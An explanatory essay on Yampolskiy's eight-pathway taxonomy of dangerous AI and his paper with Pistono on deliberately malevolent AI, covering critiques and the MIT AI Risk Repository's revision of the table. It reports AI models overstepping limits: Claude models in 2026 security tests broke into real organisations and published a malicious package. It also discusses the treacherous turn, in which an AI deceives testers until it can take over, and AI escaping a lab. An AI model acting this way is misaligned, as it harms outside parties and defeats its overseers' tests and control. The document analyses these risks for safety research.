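# Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 papers on how AI becomes dangerous and on deliberately malevolent AI

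## The two papers and the eight pathways to dangerous AI

Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. In 2015 and 2016 he produced two short papers about how an AI system could become dangerous. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) sorts the possibilities by cause and timing into a table of eight cells. Researchers at MIT later revised the table to help organise a database of AI risks. Pistono and Yampolskiy's *Unethical Research* (2016) is about AI that somebody makes harmful on purpose. Both papers consist of classification and argument, mostly about systems that did not yet exist, and neither reports an experiment.

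### The authors, the venues and the money

Yampolskiy came to the subject from computer security. He earned his doctorate in 2008 with a thesis on detecting intruders in computer systems. By 2016 he was a tenured associate professor at Louisville and, according to his author page on the website The Conversation, the founding director of the university's Cyber Security Lab. He had just published a book, *Artificial Superintelligence: a Futuristic Approach*. His co-author, Federico Pistono, signed their paper as an "independent researcher". In a 2016 blog post, *I am Federico Pistono, AI researcher*, Pistono gives his background as the University of Verona and Singularity University, and mentions his book, *Robots Will Steal Your Job, But That's OK*.

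Yampolskiy posted the taxonomy on the preprint server arXiv in November 2015 and took it to a workshop on AI, ethics and society in Phoenix, Arizona, on 12 and 13 February 2016. The workshop was part of the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The paper takes up six pages of the proceedings, under the slightly longer title *Taxonomy of pathways to dangerous artificial intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2016). *Unethical Research* followed on arXiv in May 2016. The programme of the University of Oxford's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* workshop lists its authors for a talk on 9 July 2016, immediately before the main International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI-16) in New York. Both are workshop papers and were not part of the main programmes of the conferences usually named with them.

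A grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, paid for part of Yampolskiy's work on both papers. It went to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank under Seth Baum. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Seth Baum*, gives the recommended amount as $100,000. Baum announced in *FLI Artificial Superintelligence Project* that the money came from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. Baum led the project, and the other team members were Tony Barrett and Yampolskiy. They planned to model the steps by which people might build an AI that surpasses humans, and to estimate how likely each step was. Kumar lists both papers among the grant's publications, but neither gives a probability for any of the dangers it describes.

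### The question and the table

Yampolskiy asked, "How did AI become hazardous?" He took the term "AI hazard" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2011 typology of information hazards, which are risks that arise from spreading true information. Bostrom defined an AI hazard as a computer-related risk that comes mainly from a program's cognitive sophistication rather than from the particular machinery it initially controls. A heavy factory robot that crushes a worker is dangerous, but it is not an AI hazard by this definition.

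Yampolskiy knew of two earlier attempts to list what could go wrong. Özkural (2014), in *Godseed*, considered the risks of eleven very general goals that a designer might give an AI, such as "maximize intelligence", "seek pleasure" and "survive", though much of the paper attacks the idea that a misprogrammed AI could wipe people out. Turchin (2015), in *A Map: AGI Failures Modes and Levels*, arranged failures by stage of development: before an AI starts to improve itself, during its rapid rise, and after it has taken over the world.

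Neither list systematically covers where the dangerous property came from. Özkural's list includes an AI that seeks to acquire control, however it got that goal. Yampolskiy wanted to know whether a person had put the property there deliberately, a programmer had made a mistake, or the system had developed it by rewriting itself. He thought that handling a dangerous system properly requires understanding how it became dangerous. He believed his was the first systematic classification of these pathways. He did not match a remedy to each one, and for solutions he referred readers to an earlier survey he had written with Kaj Sotala.

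The table has two rows for timing and four columns for cause. Three of the causes are external to the AI system: a deliberate act, a mistake, and something in the system's surroundings. The fourth is internal, a change the system makes to itself, which Yampolskiy labels "independently". Each combination of timing and cause is a pathway, identified by a letter.

| When the system became dangerous | External cause: on purpose | External cause: by mistake | External cause: environment | Internal cause: independently |
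|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | a | c | e | g |
| After deployment | b | d | f | h |

Yampolskiy never defines deployment. The word usually means the point at which a system goes into use, and most but not all of his examples fit that meaning.

### On purpose: pathways a and b

In pathway a, somebody makes the system dangerous before it goes into use. The clearest case is software designed to do harm. Yampolskiy starts from viruses, spyware and Trojan horses and imagines the same programs with real intelligence. Robot soldiers, drones and cyber weapons also belong in this pathway. He considers these weapons the main type of purposefully dangerous machine and finds that unsurprising because, he writes, militaries fund a majority of AI researchers, though he cites no source for this. Another case is software that commits crimes while its creator stays out of reach of the law. His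 real-world example, from January 2015, is a program that bought illegal goods from hidden internet sites.

Pathway a also includes systems that their makers meant to be safe. A programmer, a tester or even a janitor with the right access could sabotage the software during development. Hackers could break into an unfinished project and change its source code, or somebody could deliberately train the system on wrong or unsafe data. The cell therefore covers both wholly hostile projects and projects with a single hostile insider.

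In pathway b, someone turns a safe system to harmful ends after it has been deployed. They might lie to it or order it to do something illegal or dangerous. Yampolskiy expected this to get easier once people could buy AI off the shelf and "just add goals". They might also hack it. His best-known example concerns the fitness function, the score that a system tries to raise. Suppose an AI is trying to cure cancer, and an intruder flips one sign in that function from plus to minus. The system would then use the same skill to maximise the number of cancer cases.

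Other examples under b are more fanciful, such as an AI that gives in to blackmail because someone has threatened a person it cares about. In the last example, a laboratory confines an unsafe AI for testing, with no intention of deploying it, and hackers or campaigners for machine rights help it escape. This fits awkwardly in the row for dangers after deployment, but Yampolskiy seems to count any release, authorised or not, as deployment.

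### By mistake: pathways c and d

Pathway c covers errors in design, which Yampolskiy calls probably the most talked-about source of future trouble with AI. Some are simple bugs, or fitness functions that give one consideration far too much weight. Others are misalignment, where a system pursues something other than what its makers or users intended. Designers might also fail to make a system corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off. That would make every other design error worse, because people who found one could not fix it.

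Yampolskiy gives a stranger example, in which well-meaning engineers upload an unvetted person's brain as the base for an AI. The resulting AI has human greed and envy along with human intelligence, all in a far more powerful form.

One of the examples under c looks more like a conflict of values than an engineering mistake. Yampolskiy imagines an AI that the Islamic State builds to enforce Sharia law and another that the West builds to enforce liberal democracy. Each works as its makers intended, but would look malevolent to the other side.

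In pathway d, the mistake happens or is discovered after the system is in use. The system can misinterpret a spoken command, since "recognize speech using common sense" sounds like "wreck a nice beach you sing calm incense". A user might give a badly thought-out order and regret it. An interface that reads the user's thoughts directly to save effort might carry out subconscious wishes or even nightmares. Yampolskiy also worries about systems that only answer questions within one field, since they could still seek more computing power regardless of the consequences. An AI assigned to protect humanity could start to act like an overly strict parent.

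Many of the problems in d start before launch. The first items Yampolskiy lists under it are bugs, design mistakes and misaligned goals that nobody detected before launch. Whether such a case belongs in c or d depends on whether the danger begins with the flaw or with the later harm. His wording allows both readings, because he describes the table as sorting systems by the stage at which they "became dangerous", and in the next sentence by the stage at which they acquired their undesirable properties.

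### The environment: pathways e and f

Under pathway e, people obtain a complete AI from an unknown source without having designed it. In the leading example, radio astronomers searching for extraterrestrial intelligence might pick up a transmission that contains an AI, with no guarantee that it is friendly to humans. Yampolskiy's other examples are automated searches through the space of all possible minds, uploads of animal minds, and, most speculative, the side effects of running stretches of "junk" DNA as if they were computer code. He concedes that people are most likely to get advanced AI by designing or evolving it themselves.

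Pathway f is a physical accident to a system already in use. Manufacturing defects and cosmic rays occasionally flip a single bit in a computer's hardware. If a system's friendliness depended on that bit, the flip would make it unfriendly. Yampolskiy writes that the chance is tiny but above zero, and that engineers should address it. Of the eight pathways, this one has the clearest mechanism and is the easiest to imagine fixing, since engineers can avoid making a safety property depend on one bit.

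### Independently: pathways g and h

The last column depends on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly improves its own design. Yampolskiy thought that growing a small "seed" AI this way was one of the most likely routes to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than people in all or nearly all domains. In pathway g, the AI becomes dangerous during that growth. It might become self-aware, independent or emotional, and so less likely to follow the rules its makers built in. Its need for resources would also grow, possibly at the expense of all life on Earth.

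This seems to conflict with the opening of the paper, where Yampolskiy calls the science-fiction story of machines that become self-aware and rebel "probably the least likely path" to dangerous AI. Both statements can be true, since a likely route to superintelligence need not be a likely route to rebellion, but he does not explain the difference. In *Fighting malevolent AI*, his popular summary for The Conversation, he went further, calling deliberate acts, engineering mistakes and the environment "much more likely" causes than a self-aware revolt. Taken literally, that ranks even environmental causes such as alien signals and cosmic rays above a revolt. He offers no figures for any pathway, so these rankings are best read as his hunches.

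Pathway h concerns a self-improving AI that has already passed the human level. One danger is wireheading, in which a system tampers with its own reward signal instead of doing the work that would earn the reward. Another is that a very capable system might check its beliefs against the world, conclude that its safety mechanisms are mere biases, and remove them. Several AIs that are harmless individually might also be dangerous as a group. The most enduring example is the "treacherous turn", which Yampolskiy borrowed from Bostrom. In it, a system behaves well for years and passes every relevant test, but only because it is waiting until it can take over. The pathway also includes a milder case that had actually happened, in which IBM's question-answering system Watson began to swear after learning from the Urban Dictionary, a slang website.

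### Caveats and loose words

Yampolskiy acknowledged that the scheme is rough. A system can pick up harmful properties both before and after deployment, so the two rows are not mutually exclusive. Most of the problems he describes would fit several cells, and he put each where he thought it most likely to occur. For self-improving systems, he found the line between the rows "very blurry" because they never stop changing. He suggested dividing g from h by whether the AI has reached human-level ability, so the last column, unlike the other three, is not split at deployment. The scheme also has no obvious cell for another risk he raised, that a benign and properly designed system may still be a serious danger simply because it is so intelligent and fast.

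Bad data falls under several pathways. When somebody supplies it deliberately, it belongs to pathway a. Watson's swearing, which Yampolskiy attributes to bad data, is in h, although Watson was not a superhuman system redesigning itself. In *人工智能领域的安全、防御与未来*, slides for a Chinese webinar, Yampolskiy (2023) listed bad data among the engineering mistakes of c and d.

The vocabulary causes more trouble than the overlaps. Within one abstract, Yampolskiy uses "dangerous" AI, "malicious" AI and "malevolent" AI interchangeably. Under pathway c, a careless brain upload produces a "malevolent intelligent system", although everyone involved meant well. In *Unethical Research*, Pistono and Yampolskiy write that a system could "become malevolent" unintentionally, through a programming error or a hardware failure, though in everyday English malevolence implies ill will. Their main subject requires a much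 narrower sense of malevolent AI, as a system that somebody has deliberately built or altered to do harm. This sense also excludes misuse, in which people do harm with an AI system that wasn't built for that purpose. Yampolskiy's table has no separate category for misuse, and his example of a user who gives a safe system illegal orders falls under pathway b.

Even the narrow sense has an unclear boundary. The copy of *Taxonomy of pathways to dangerous artificial intelligence* in Louisville's repository has a sentence missing from the arXiv text. There Yampolskiy says that distinguishing a "malevolent AI" from a merely more effective military weapon is an important problem for AI safety research, but he does not pursue it further.

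### From the taxonomy to *Unethical Research*

Yampolskiy says the main argument of his taxonomy is that intentional malevolent design is the most important problem in AI safety, and *Unethical Research* deals only with that problem. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, call it a "follow up paper" (the second author is a joke about Microsoft's spell-checker). In *Unethical Research*, Pistono and Yampolskiy list eleven kinds of people and organisations that might want a malevolent AI, from armies and corporations to doomsday cults. They describe conditions that would help such a project, chiefly secrecy and a lack of expert oversight, and then the damage the AI could do to economies and governments. They present this work as a service to defenders, as in computer security, where researchers routinely publish attacks.

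Pistono and Yampolskiy cite the taxonomy when they predict that people will one day produce hazardous AI as deliberately as they now produce computer viruses. In their conclusion they name two ways for harmful goals to get into a superintelligence. Its designers can put them in from the start (pathway a), or a buyer can add them later to an off-the-shelf system (pathway b). The match with b is looser, because their introduction lists software with poor protection against hackers among the unintentional problems they mean to set aside, whereas in the taxonomy a hacked system is a standard case of deliberate harm. Most of what they go on to describe belongs to pathway a, the system that is hostile by design.

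## How well the eight pathways sort real risks

Some people who have worked with Yampolskiy's table think it is simple and complete enough to build on, while others think its categories overlap as soon as someone tries to sort real risks with them. The best evidence for both views comes from the AI Risk Repository, a public database led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its makers chose the table as their starting point and then rebuilt most of it.

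### Two smaller reuses

Two writers had already applied the table on a smaller scale. Otjacques (2017), in *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions*, asked what companies should disclose about software that makes business decisions. He went through all eight pathways with machine learning in mind and knew of no actual case of pathway e, in which the AI comes from an unknown source. He put one experiment under pathway b (on purpose, after deployment). Researchers had placed stickers on a Stop sign, and an image classifier read it as a speed limit sign in every test. The attack was deliberate but changed only the AI system's surroundings, so it could arguably also fit in the environment column.

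Carlson (2019), in *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology*, treated each pathway as a problem to solve and proposed eleven safeguards. Most of them use blockchains, which are shared records that no single party can quietly alter. Sabotage by an impostor needed one safeguard, secure identity checks, while sabotage by somebody with legitimate access needed nine. Carlson accepted that the pathways overlap but thought this helpful, because a safeguard missed under one pathway may turn up under another.

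That is a fair defence of the table as a checklist, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to count risks, since counting requires each risk to fit in only one category.

### Why the Repository started from the table

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 published documents on AI risk, keeping the original wording where they could. They sorted the risks using best-fit framework synthesis, in which researchers try an existing scheme on a sample, look at what doesn't fit, revise the scheme and repeat.

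They picked Yampolskiy's table to classify causes because it was simple and comprehensive, and because his paper, with 116 citations, was the fifth most cited of those they had identified. They also wrote that the table defined its categories well enough. This was not entirely true, because they had to define deployment themselves, as the point when end users, and not just developers, are using a product.

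The praise for comprehensiveness applies only to causes. For harms, the team built a separate list of 24 types, starting from another group's work on language models. Yampolskiy's paper touched on four of the 24, while the average source document covered eight. The team classified nothing in his paper as discrimination, misinformation or socioeconomic harm. This is not a serious fault in a table of causes, but a reader who used the table as a full list of harms would miss a lot.

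### What three rounds of revision changed

Yampolskiy's columns combine the question of whether a danger came from outside or inside the AI system with the question of whether anyone intended it. Slattery and colleagues separated the two before coding anything. In their version, "cause" could be internal or external, and a new variable, intent, could be intentional, unintentional or environmental. Both variables also had options for risks that fitted more than one value or were unclear.

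Three of the researchers then tried the scheme on a set of risks and found "cause" too broad, since intent and timing are also part of what causes a harm. They had mostly been recording who or what acted, so they replaced "cause" with "actor". They also noticed that whenever they chose "environmental" as the intent, they meant that no one had acted. They could have marked all those risks as unintentional, so they made the environment a type of actor instead of a type of intent.

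In the second round, two coders found that most of the clearly described risks fell under one of two main options for each variable. They cut each variable to those two options plus "other". This moved the environment from its own category into "other", which also includes vague descriptions and harms arising from people and AI together.

Four experts and potential users reviewed the result in the third round. One objected that "actor" blurs the line between an agent and a tool, since a gun is involved in a killing but is not an actor. The team changed the word to "entity" and rewrote its definitions of intent, which two coders had found insufficiently detailed. One expert asked for the severity and probability of each risk, which the team left for future work.

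The final scheme has three variables. Entity is human, AI or other. Intent is intentional if the risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal and unintentional if it is unexpected, so an AI does not have to be conscious for a risk to be labelled intentional. Timing is before deployment, after deployment or other.

### What the first translation lost

Before the revisions, the team had translated each of the eight pathways into its new terms. It classed pathways g and h, the two in which an AI changes itself, as "internal" and "unintentional". The second label makes sense if intent means that of the system's builders, who presumably did not want it to turn on them. But the team's question to coders also covered the AI system's own intention, and pathway h includes the treacherous turn, in which the AI's deception is deliberate. Unintentional is also the label for Watson's swearing, so the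 classification leaves out the deliberate deception that makes the treacherous turn more alarming.

The final scheme fixed this by allowing an AI to be the entity behind an intentional act. Intentional acts by an AI account for at least 8% of all coded risks. They also account for 51% of the risks about an AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, which are the risks people usually have in mind when they worry about misaligned AI. Only 6% of that group are unintentional acts by an AI. The first translation would have left about half of the group without a correct pathway.

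### What the Repository counted

The researchers coded 1,480 of the 1,725 risks, or 86%. Of the rest, 136 had too little information to code, and the team discarded 87 that did not meet its definition of a risk. In the source documents, humans caused 38% of the coded risks and AI systems caused 42%. Intentional and unintentional risks each made up 35%. 13% of the risks occurred before deployment and 62% after it.

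The next table combines the three variables. It leaves out risks whose entity or intent was "other", so the figures do not add up to 100%.

| Timing | Human, intentional | Human, unintentional | AI, intentional | AI, unintentional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | 2% | 3% | under 2% | 2% |
| After deployment | 18% | 4% | 5% | 14% |
| Both or unclear | 3% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

The largest group, at 18%, is intentional human acts after deployment, while those before deployment make up 2%. There are two problems with reading the 2% as the share of attention that deliberately malevolent design receives.

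These shares count mentions in documents, so a danger listed in fifty documents can enter the database fifty times while one that only one author thought of enters once, however likely or severe each is. The shares also shift as the collection grows. When MIT launched the database, AI systems accounted for 51% of the risks and humans for 34%, according to ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*.

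The other problem is that Yampolskiy classified systems by when they became dangerous, whereas the Repository classifies risks by when they occur. Suppose an army builds a drone to kill civilians and then uses it. The drone was dangerous from the start, so Yampolskiy would put it in pathway a, before deployment. A Repository coder who read about the killings could reasonably choose "after deployment". In the database's category for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, coders placed 89% of the risks after deployment and 3% before. Many of those risks are misuse of ordinary systems, which Yampolskiy would also put after deployment. But some of the 18% probably belongs in his pathway a, and the published figures don't show how much.

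Yampolskiy's "independently" column covers only changes that a system makes to itself, so the 42% for AI systems is not a count of that column. If a model discriminates because its developers trained it on incomplete data, the cause is a human mistake in Yampolskiy's table. The Repository's coders, however, classified 64% of unfair discrimination risks as unintentional acts by an AI.

There is less evidence on whether the categories still overlap than the size of the database suggests. One person coded each risk and discussed it with the team where needed. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally tested whether outsiders would sort new risks the same way. Intent was coded as "other" for 30% of the risks, in large part because source documents did not specify whether anyone intended the harm.

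### A flipped sign in 2019

Real incidents are a better test than lines in a risk framework because they come with more detail. One closely matches an example in Yampolskiy's paper. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) were training a language model to write text that people would rate highly. They used human ratings to train a second model to predict what people would like, and its predictions served as the reward that the language model learned to increase. A separate penalty kept the writing close to natural language.

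While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would normally have led to gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model kept writing fluently while being trained towards the lowest possible ratings. The instructions told raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model quickly learned to produce only that, however innocent the opening it had to continue. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only once it had finished.

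A reversed sign can fall under three of the eight pathways, depending on how it arises. In Yampolskiy's cancer example, a hack reversed the sign in a system already in use, which is pathway b. The 2019 accident was a programming error during development, which is pathway c. Otjacques put a reversed sign under pathway f, where a fault in the hardware that stores the system caused it.

This isn't necessarily a weakness, because hackers, careless programmers and faulty chips call for different precautions, and the table keeps them apart. The Repository's scheme does too, and the 2019 case fits easily into it as human, unintentional and before deployment. But neither scheme groups dangers that the same safeguard would catch. Ziegler and colleagues suggested a mechanism like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which would let any rater who saw the output going wrong stop the training. This would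 work equally well whether someone had reversed the sign by accident or as sabotage.

### Break-ins during tests in 2026

A more recent case is much harder to place. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. In September it published a longer analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth incident. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

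In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems and the name matched the fictional target's.

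At first Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real systems because they took them for part of a simulation. By September it had changed its mind. Investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement in its written reasoning for about 1% of its actions. The investigators also re-ran parts of the incident with stronger hints that the internet was real, but the model behaved much the same. Only telling it outright that the target was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning had been biased towards carrying on. It looked for the origin of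 this bias in their training and found no single root cause.

Pathway c, a mistake before deployment, is probably the best fit for these incidents, with d, a mistake after deployment, close behind. Nobody meant to connect the tests to the internet, but that mistake was in the test network, and the models' own conduct turned it into break-ins. In one of the incidents, an internal research model did stop once it worked out that its surroundings were real, although it usually carried on when investigators re-ran the scene. Pathway c fits if the recklessness came from flawed training, which Anthropic could not establish. The "independently" column fits less well because the models, although they picked their own way to a goal, did not modify themselves. The timing is also unclear. Anthropic runs this kind of test before release, but the harm reached the outside world, and Yampolskiy counts an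 escape from a laboratory as a danger after deployment.

The Repository's scheme does somewhat better, mainly because it allows for intentional acts by an AI. Opus 4.7 fits that description fairly well because it knowingly attacked a real company in pursuit of its goal. With Mythos 5, the break-in was an expected result of pursuing the goal, but the investigators could not settle whether the model expected to harm real outsiders. The timing would count as "before deployment" if deployment means release to end users.

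The Repository's coders follow the source's description, so their choice of entity depends on whose account they read. They would probably have coded the same events as an unintentional human error from the July report and as an intentional act by an AI from the September one. Three separate variables at least let a coder record which part is in doubt, which a single letter from a to h does not.

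## Whether deliberately malevolent AI is the greatest and most neglected danger

The table doesn't rank the pathways by danger. Yampolskiy ranked malevolent design as the greatest danger for separate reasons, and he and Pistono then claimed that nobody had published on how to create a malevolent AI. The two claims need different evidence, since people may neglect a danger because it is small.

### The case for putting malevolence first

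Yampolskiy argues that deliberately malevolent AI is the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against, because its designer can build in every fault that other designers introduce by accident. Once AI is widespread, he writes, little could stop people from making a hostile system or turning a safe one hostile. He considers one safeguard, a "singleton", which is a benevolent early superintelligence powerful enough to stop anyone from building a malevolent one. He expects this to fail, because a hostile system might come first or the singleton might not be capable enough. He also thinks very little can be done until deliberately creating malevolent AI is a crime.

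Part of the argument is aimed at critics of AI safety research, who had said that the feared dangers are side effects of particular designs and may never appear. That objection doesn't apply to an AI whose maker intended it to be dangerous. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) goes further and calls malevolent AI the strongest argument against the sceptics. He reasons that engineers may prevent any given accident, but nothing seems able to stop a person who sets out to build a dangerous AI.

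Plenty of people might want to. Pistono and Yampolskiy list eleven kinds of actor and call the list far from complete.

| Actor | What they might want from a malevolent AI |
|---|---|
| Militaries | Dominance, through cyber-weapons and robot soldiers |
| Governments | Control of their people, or the fall of other governments |
| Corporations | A monopoly, by illegal means |
| Villains | To take over the world |
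| Black-hat hackers | To steal information and resources, or wreck computer infrastructure |
| Doomsday cults | The end of the world |
| Depressed people | Suicide by AI |
| Psychopaths | A place in the history books |
| Criminals | A proxy that takes the risk and the blame |
| AI risk deniers | To show that AI is safe, ignoring caution |
| Unethical AI safety researchers | A problem that justifies their funding and jobs |

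This is decent evidence of motive, but it doesn't show that attempts are likely to succeed. Pistono and Yampolskiy grant that these actors would differ in competence but don't estimate how many could build an advanced AI. The risk deniers are careless but intend no harm, so they aren't malevolent in the narrow sense.

Later in 2016, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker concluded that a safety mechanism is not functional unless it is designed to resist malevolent people. An off switch, for instance, protects nobody if the person who controls it wants the system to cause harm. This seems right even if malevolence is not the greatest danger, since it only requires that some malevolent people exist and can get access to the system.

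### A worse worst case is not a larger expected harm

Yampolskiy argues that deliberately malevolent AI is the most dangerous kind because it can include every other fault. This inference is weak because expected harm is the probability of an outcome multiplied by the harm it would do, and his argument covers only the harm.

Some invented numbers illustrate the gap. Suppose a malevolent AI has a 1% chance of arising and would do 1,000 units of harm, while an accidentally dangerous one has a 20% chance and would do 100 units.

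- Malevolent AI: 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units of expected harm
- Accidentally dangerous AI: 0.20 × 100 = 20 units of expected harm

The accident is the bigger worry here, although it would do only a tenth of the damage. With these levels of harm, malevolence is the bigger worry only if accidents are less than ten times as likely.

The difference in harm may also be smaller than tenfold. If a misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone, a deliberately hostile one could not kill more, so the two would differ only in how likely they are to cause extinction. However, Pistono and Yampolskiy describe some outcomes that an accident would be unlikely to produce, such as an AI that uses perfect knowledge of human physiology to torture people.

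Nobody has good figures for those probabilities. The Repository's shares for intentional human acts, 2% before deployment and 18% after, are based on counts of mentions in documents. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker compiled a timeline of AI failures from 1959 to 2016, but they left out hacking and other intentional causes, so it can't be used to compare accidental and intentional failures. They predicted that accidents and premeditated incidents would both grow as AI became more capable, but didn't say which would be more common.

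Yampolskiy has a stronger case when he says that malevolent AI is the hardest kind to defend against. A hostile designer can choose faults that engineers' tests miss, whereas an ordinary bug doesn't adapt to those tests. Pistono and Yampolskiy also expect such designers to add defences against anyone who tries to repair the system. But a misaligned AI that makes a treacherous turn would hide its faults too, so the argument is strongest when malevolent AI is compared with simple accidents.

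### Misalignment as the greater danger

In October 2015, a month before Yampolskiy posted the taxonomy, the physicist Stephen Hawking expressed what sounds like the opposite view. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote in an online answer reprinted in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015). He compared humanity to ants that drown when the person in charge of a hydroelectric project floods their land, even though that person doesn't hate ants.

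The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Hawking was answering a teacher's question about "evil AI" of the kind in the *Terminator* films, and he denied that a machine would need to be malicious to be dangerous. He did not compare misaligned machines with malicious designers.

His position suggests a good argument about probability, which Yampolskiy's case lacks. Any developer can make a mistake, but presumably only a few want to do harm, so misalignment threatens many more projects than malice does. For example, the break-ins by Anthropic's models during security tests in 2026 caused harm that nobody at the company intended.

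A malevolent designer might also be unable to succeed. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that operators cannot use an artificial general intelligence (AGI) to set up a dictatorship if it is not aligned with them, because they cannot make it follow their plans. By AGI they mean AI superior to people at virtually every kind of thinking. On this view, a designer can't make an AI reliably evil without also being able to make it reliably good, so malevolence becomes a serious danger only once alignment is at least partly solved.

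Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a partly aligned system might still carry out a single harmful order, which could be catastrophic if the system is very powerful. They also distinguish an AI whose goals match its operator's at present from one whose goals keep matching as the operator's change. A single attack might not need the match to last, as a long campaign would.

Destruction also takes less precision than conquest. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that people need very specific conditions to flourish, so most goals an AGI could have would be bad for them. A doomsday cult could therefore miss its intended goal by a wide margin and still get the result it wanted. A government or a criminal gang could not, because an AI it can't steer threatens it along with everybody else. For AGI, the objection therefore applies to most of the actors on the list, but not to those who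 simply want destruction. Those actors are probably among the least able to build an AGI themselves.

### Hostile governments and dangerous competition

The economist Bryan Caplan agreed with Yampolskiy about where dangerous AI would come from. In a March 2016 blog post answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, Caplan found it plausible that AIs could be dangerous, "though only because many governments will create un-nice AIs on purpose". But he thought this no scarier than the hostile governments that already exist. A greater role for AI even made him a little less worried, because human error and passion had mattered so much in nuclear politics.

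One of Caplan's readers pointed out that Caplan had accepted that an AI with a harmless-sounding goal, such as making paperclips, might destroy people for their raw materials without hating them. If so, dangerous AI could arise by accident, without a hostile government.

Yampolskiy answered the general form of Caplan's view in 2021. He wrote that human defenders can often stop human attackers, but a more intelligent AI could do more damage and be harder to defeat, and it might find ways to cause harm that no person would think of. This argument holds only if AI becomes much more capable than the people it faces, and Caplan disputed that premise. He saw no reason to expect very rapid gains, and said he would be grateful to have self-driving cars within ten years. Companies were running driverless taxis well before the ten years were up, so he was too pessimistic about at least that technology.

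Others focus on the conditions that produce a hostile government. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, object that discussions of misuse and accidents tend to cover only the last step before a harm. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person after engineers had switched off its emergency brake. The car had detected the victim in time for the brake to prevent the crash, though commentators first blamed its vision system. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad compared with its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive.

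The same reasoning applies to the militaries on Pistono and Yampolskiy's list. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who thought the US would turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage. Two states that think this way could end up with weapons that belong in pathway a, though neither wanted a war. Removing one bad leader might change little. A law against malevolent AI would not obviously help either, because each state would call its own system defensive.

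Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask analysts to study social conditions alongside misuse and accidents. They do not claim that social conditions are the greatest danger, but if they are right, "malevolent" is sometimes a poor description of the people who build hostile AI, and ranking dangers by motive misses part of the cause.

### Yum's argument that easier alignment helps malevolent designers

The philosopher Inchul Yum has made one of the most detailed recent arguments about malevolent design. He was responding to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who argued in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (2023) that language agents would be easier to control than other types of AI. A language agent is built around a large language model and stores its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. Its makers can state a goal in words instead of devising a mathematical reward, and can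 read its plans to see what it is about to do.

A language agent's common sense might also help it apply a goal in new situations. In one experiment, an AI learned to open chests with keys in a setting where keys were scarce. When researchers moved it to a setting with plenty of keys and few chests, it kept hoarding keys. An agent that knows what keys are for should collect only as many as it needs.

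Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, accepts all this and concludes that if language agents make it easier to align AI with human intentions, they also make it easier to align AI with harmful ones. That makes harmful systems more likely, and Yum thinks language agents will probably do more harm than good as a result. His reasons are that some harms, such as an engineered pandemic, are irreversible, that criminals don't wait for regulatory approval, and that causing damage is easier than sustaining a benefit.

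Yum doubts that developers could restrict language agents to responsible users, because hackers steal software and dishonest people pass background checks. He also doubts that built-in refusals would work, since users keep finding ways around them. He rejects the objection that misaligned AI is dangerous enough already, arguing that misalignment often produces only nonsense, such as a failed Christmas carol, while an AI aligned with a destructive purpose would almost always be dangerous. He cites Yampolskiy's ranking in support.

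In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini agrees that there may be a trade-off but doesn't think Yum has shown which side outweighs the other. Many of the harms Yum lists, such as mass surveillance, depend on technology that will arrive whether or not anybody solves alignment. The right comparison is between the expected harm with language agents and without them. Yum's list also omits a catastrophe caused by misalignment, which language agents are supposed to make less likely. Failed carols offer little reassurance, because the worry is about advanced systems that competently pursue the wrong goal.

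Kirk-Giannini has the stronger argument in this exchange. Yum gives good reasons to think that easier alignment helps malevolent designers, and Kirk-Giannini largely grants this. But Yum's larger conclusion, like Yampolskiy's ranking, compares bad outcomes without comparing how likely they are. Yum calls that part of his case speculative, and he does not recommend giving up language agents.

The narrower point has support from AI developers. Constitutional AI is a training method in which a language model provides the feedback instead of people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote its creators, who acknowledged that the method could make "pernicious systems" easier to train.

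### How neglected the subject was, and is

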